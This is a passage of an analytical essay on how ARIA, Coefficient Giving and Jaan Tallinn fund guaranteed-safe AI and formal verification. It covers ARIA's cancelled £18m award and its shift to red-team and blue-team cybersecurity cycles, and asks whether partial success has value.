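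| Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt only mainstream AI | A safeguarded system at work in a critical operation | An organisation keeps the system in production use |

Success in any one of these was supposed to make the programme valuable, and success in all three was supposed to open a scalable path to safe transformative AI. The step from three successes to that path was larger than it looks, because all three could have succeeded without anyone building a world model of something poorly understood, such as the effect of a new virus on the body. Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already agree on how the system works, can measure it in detail and can predict it reasonably well, so that the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. This was sensible for a first demonstration.

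ARIA also expected to gain from changing people's minds. ARIA (2024) quoted its then chief executive, Ilan Gur, as saying that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". If so, a demonstration that earned very little could still have a large payoff, and much of it might arrive suddenly, when enough sceptics were persuaded.

Dalrymple soon revised the plan to make the second demonstration less strict. He accepted verifiers from level 7 upwards, one level below those he and his colleagues had counted as strong. So ARIA was willing to pay for a weaker guarantee well before it changed direction.

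### The £18m award

ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals offered the whole £18m to one UK non-profit for work in 2026 and 2027. The winner would keep frontier AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. Applicants could use up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about governance, security and money. They also needed other funders to commit at least £3.6m, though these commitments could be conditional on winning the award.

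ARIA was so demanding because Dalrymple thought that this part of the programme, if it worked, would make AI less prone to accidents but also substantially easier to misuse. He therefore wanted the work to stay secret by default, while the platform would be open to everyone.

ARIA ran the award in stages, first funding up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then opening the main competition to them and to new applicants. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the award went no further. He said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, so a dedicated team would be much less valuable. When he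 told colleagues that they would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

His reasons concern marginal value and don't require any change in the payoff curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the award would have raised the chance of having the necessary AI in time from 20 to 70 per cent. If AI companies alone now bring that chance to 80 per cent, and the award would raise it to 90, the award's contribution has fallen from 50 percentage points to 10, although the AI would be as useful as before. ARIA had asked applicants to make this comparison by predicting how their measures of progress would improve through their own work and through general advances in AI.

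If the parts of the programme are complementary, the same news makes the other parts more valuable. In Kremer's model, suppose AI companies raise the machine-learning component from 0.3 to 0.9 while the application stays at 0.3. Improving the platform from 0.3 to 0.4 then adds 0.027 of the full value, instead of 0.009. Moving the £18m to tools could therefore be the right decision even for a funder who thought only the complete guarantee was worth anything.

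Still, AI companies will probably supply only some of what the award was meant to buy. They have commercial reasons to build models that write proofs, but it is less clear why they would train controllers that other people can easily verify. They also do not have to adopt the governance that ARIA required of applicants. So no one has yet run the test that Dalrymple designed for the objection about economic competitiveness.

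The cancelled award also left a gap in the rest of the programme, because its holder was supposed to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. In her revised plan, Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the questions ARIA still has to settle.

### The plan after May 2026

Ammann, who had helped Dalrymple run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's May 2026 plan confirmed that the £18m had gone to tools. The original platform was mainly for systems that control physical equipment, but the new toolkit is also meant to cover software, computer hardware and scientific models.

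Ammann also judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead focus on societal resilience, which here mostly means making the systems society depends on harder to attack or break. She expects the programme to have three kinds of impact. Direct impact comes from the verified systems that funded teams build, which users can compare with what they already have. Ecosystem impact comes from other people using the open-source toolkit. Discursive impact comes from working examples that change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann expects direct impact to be the easiest to measure before then.

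In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. It says on its programme page that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do serious harm as well as good. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. But if anyone can already use dangerous AI through an ordinary service, a gatekeeper around some systems does not restrain the others.

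The applications money now goes to cybersecurity. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals offers £20m, with about £2.5m to £3.5m for each of three to six "blue teams" and £2m to £3m for one red team. The blue teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and the red team attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and verifying, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. A team that started in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles before the work ends in November 2027.

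This arrangement gives ARIA far more chances to change its mind than a single £18m award would have. It also favours targets that a team can finish in six weeks, possibly as one step in a longer series, over projects that would take two years to produce anything, even if the longer projects have a higher expected value.

The call contains arguments for both payoff curves. ARIA observes that defenders must secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of flaws, which suggests an all-or-nothing payoff. It also argues for extending proofs from the source code to the compiled program and eventually the processor, because each further layer removes whole classes of attack. That would be a graduated payoff, at least against attackers who can't easily switch to an unverified layer, though ARIA expects AI to make switching easier.

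ARIA's estimate of the benefits covers only the payoff from a complete solution. ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year, and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of it to attacks that don't rely on phishing, social engineering or a compromised supplier. It concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least £1 trillion a year. At that value, the expected benefit from one year would cover a £20m call even if the chance of success were only 1 in 50,000. But nobody can tell a 1 in 50,000 chance from a 1 in 500,000 chance, so the calculation is little help in deciding whether to fund the work. It also leaves out attackers who would turn to phishing once the software was secure. The value of one verified firewall would be more useful to know, but the estimate doesn't include it.

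Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, makes a better case for partial success. Each patch fixes one flaw, and operators of critical systems often can't install it quickly, so attackers have time to exploit publicly known flaws. A proof can remove a whole class of flaws before release. If the verified component is a browser or an operating system, thousands of other systems benefit. The payoff then depends on how many people adopt the component, and Ammann says formal methods have never become standard in industry. This is why ARIA judges applicants partly on their plans for getting the software into use.

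### Results so far

According to its funding page in mid-November 2026, ARIA still planned to announce the winners of the first cybersecurity round in the coming months, although that round had closed on 1 July and its projects were due to start on 1 September. Blue teams can now apply at any time. ARIA planned to answer the next group of applicants on 30 November, and it may make no awards in a given round. A team accepted that day would have at most a year, or about six cycles. ARIA has therefore published no verified component or red-team report by which to judge the new plan.

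The theoretical work has continued under its original contracts. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven theory projects as active and at least seven as closed; the closed ones may simply have finished. Together, the theory projects are supposed to produce one long definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and proofs. Under the timetable published in 2025, they were to hand that definition to the software developers in September 2026.

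Work on some of the physical applications has also produced results. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The models could help a drug company even if no one ever verifies an AI controller for its deliveries. This is a graduated payoff, but a small one compared with the billions of pounds that Dalrymple had in mind for full deployment. ARIA let first-round projects like this one run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

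### Parts that kept their value, or a new goal

ARIA's changes have two possible explanations. The tools and applications may always have been worth having on their own, so it made sense to continue when the complete guarantee looked less likely. Or ARIA may have given up on the original payoff and found another use for the money.

ARIA's spending can't show whether it treated the bet as all-or-nothing or graduated. Suppose one funder values the tools at 10 units and full success at a further 1,000, with a 2 per cent chance of success, for an expected value of 30. If that chance falls to 0.2 per cent, the expected value falls to 12, and the funder should continue as long as the remaining cost is below 12. A second funder sees no value in the tools alone, so its expected value falls from 20 to 2. If the remaining cost is 8, the second funder should stop unless it finds a new use for the tools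 worth more than 6, in which case both funders keep paying the same teams.

ARIA's earlier promises are more informative. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that success with the platform alone would make the programme valuable, so the continued work on tools fits the first reading. He wrote this almost two years before the change, so he could hardly have been trying to justify it.

The applications fit the second reading better. His 2024 list of possible areas included power grids, telephone networks, medical devices, clinical trials and air traffic control. Nearly all involved running or predicting something in the physical world. Cybersecurity was not on the list. The proposed demonstration was an AI system that does a valuable job within proven limits. The blue teams will instead use AI to write secure software, which need not contain any AI. This work may be more valuable than the original demonstration,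 but it doesn't answer the objection that organisations will always prefer mainstream AI.

The idea of resilience predates 2026. Dalrymple had already expected verified systems to protect society from rogue AI, but in his plan and the accompanying game model, rival developers would restrain themselves while those defences were being built. Ammann's plan keeps the defences but doesn't rely on that restraint. If AI companies release dangerous systems before the defences are ready, it can reduce the damage but can't delay the release.

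Some chance of the original payoff remains. Dalrymple said in November 2025 that his conviction in the vision was unchanged, and Ammann describes consensus as less likely rather than impossible. Impressive verified systems could still persuade governments that gatekeepers are practical. But ARIA no longer has a line of work devoted to that outcome, so it would now be a by-product of work that ARIA justifies in other ways.

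A less flattering explanation is that a public body may find it easier to redirect money than to give it back once it has committed it. ARIA had already assigned £59m to the programme, hired staff and signed contracts. The cancelled award shows that ARIA can stop a project, but it kept the £18m inside the programme, so it had to weigh the new use of that money only against other uses there, not against every other bet it might have made.

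### Coefficient Giving and the value of partial success

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also become more careful in how it describes risky work. An older statement from Good Ventures, its partner foundation under the former name, compares large donors to baseball players who should swing for a home run, and says that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some of its grants to fail, a few to be hits, and many to do about as well as predicted. It still funds long shots. But failed bets can have real downsides, and it suspects that its own estimates are too optimistic, so it accepts uncertainty as a practical reason to choose a safer option, even when a riskier one has a high estimated value.

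Its staff usually can't assign a probability to every outcome, so they often consider the best and worst plausible cases. They prefer work that would still do a lot of good if it only partly succeeded, provided they could tolerate the worst outcome. This preference helps protect against overstated odds, which in the earlier example hurt the all-or-nothing bet far more than the graduated one. A funder who could calculate expected value exactly wouldn't need the preference, since the calculation already includes partial success.

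A funder can't tell from the best and worst cases alone whether partial success is valuable, because two projects with the same extremes may have different intermediate outcomes. The funder has to ask about those outcomes, which are the disputed ones for guaranteed-safe AI.

Coefficient Giving's account of its own grants gives some idea of what it counts as partial success. It lists its support for gene drives, a technology meant to combat malaria, among bets that have not yet paid off as hoped, because the work has advanced the science without saving lives. It counts its support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory as a hit, since other scientists now rely on the laboratory's AI tools. If Coefficient Giving applied the same standard to verification toolkits, it would probably count a technically excellent one as a disappointment, at least until somebody adopted it.

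None of the three successes Good Ventures features concerns AI safety, so they don't show how it would judge a proposal for guaranteed-safe AI. It does cite machine learning safety research as an example of work that is hard to explain to outsiders and that took its own team years to understand. It also warns that it can't always fully justify its decisions in writing, so the published reasons for a grant may leave out part of what persuaded the funder.

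Coefficient Giving also makes some multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence, and it sometimes offers more than a grantee requested. Both practices suit work that needs a large commitment before it produces anything, while ARIA's eight-week cycles suit work that can show results quickly. A proposal to spend three years on a world model of a national grid would probably have a better chance with a funder like Coefficient Giving than with one like ARIA, even if both agreed on its expected value.

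### An investment from Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has also invested in verification. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that his firm Metaplanet co-led a $2.2m funding round for Sequent, a London company. Engineers tell Sequent's product, Alan, what their software must never do, such as let a user withdraw more than their balance. An AI system then looks for a proof that the software never does these things, and a separate proof-checker has to accept the proof.

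Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads the development of Vyper, a programming language for financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The company grew out of a flaw he accidentally introduced into Vyper's compiler in 2021. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60m from the exchange Curve and other projects. Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer. For one type of Curve's pools, which hold customers' deposits, Alan has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set limit from the depositors.

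This is a partial guarantee with a buyer, so it is good evidence that the lower part of the payoff curve is above zero for some customers. The theft cost about 27 times what Sequent has just raised. But this doesn't show that philanthropists should fund more such work. Private investors have a reason to fund guarantees that customers will pay for, so donations may only replace money that would have come anyway. By ARIA's own test, such work might well succeed without ARIA.

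A graduated payoff can therefore raise the value of a field while lowering the value of a grant to it. Curve will pay to protect its depositors, but no customer has an obvious reason to pay for a specification of the harm that a general-purpose AI system might do to everyone else. The work left for donors may be the work least likely to find a buyer, where the payoff looks closest to all-or-nothing. Work on free, widely used software is an exception. Many people would benefit from a verified browser, but each can wait for someone else to pay for it.

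The Sequent deal is also weak evidence of how much Tallinn thinks the work is worth to society, because an investor profits only from the part of the benefit that a company can charge for. The size of the round doesn't show whether Metaplanet invested for the returns alone or accepted lower returns because it cares about AI safety.

### What grants and rankings cannot reveal

A grant shows that the funder expected the money to do enough good to pass its threshold, but not how much of that good was supposed to come from partial results and how much from a complete guarantee. Suppose two funders each give £3m to a team verifying a firewall. One is sure that the firewall will prevent 10 units of harm. The other expects the firewall itself to be useless, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will lead to a complete guarantee that would prevent 1,000 units. Both grants have an expected value of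 10 units, and both funders could truthfully describe the project as an important step.

The two funders would react differently to news. If researchers discovered that a complete guarantee was half as likely as they had thought, the first funder would carry on and the second would see the grant's value fall to 5. We can therefore learn more from a change of plan than from a list of awards, provided the funder learned only one thing in the meantime. But ARIA learned several things at once. AI systems became better at writing proofs, which made partial successes easier to achieve. Dangerous AI became openly available and agreement on gatekeepers became less likely, and both changes reduced the chance of the full payoff. Nobody outside ARIA can tell how much each of these developments contributed to its change of plan.

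The terms of an award also give hints, though ambiguous ones, about how the funder sees the payoff. A funder might set frequent deadlines, each with a new target, because it expects something useful from each stage, or because it cares only about full success and wants to learn quickly whether that is possible. Red-team attacks have the same ambiguity, because a failed attack is evidence about both the component and the approach behind it.

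Expert rankings would not settle whether the payoff is all-or-nothing or graduated. If a survey asked researchers which kinds of safety work were most promising, they might rank formal verification low for very different reasons. One might think that a complete guarantee would be enormously valuable but is almost certainly impossible. Another might expect many modest successes that matter little for catastrophic risk. A third might believe that companies and governments already fund enough of this work. The first would reject a graduated payoff curve and the second would accept one, but the third's answer would not show which curve they believe in.

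Asking about particular outcomes would be more revealing. Respondents could say what share of the value of full success the programme would achieve if it produced only a verified controller for one regional grid. They could then estimate the probability of each outcome separately and say what another £10m would change. Funders could answer the same questions before they make a grant. If ARIA had published such figures in 2024, readers could now check whether the verified software it is paying for was part of the original bet.
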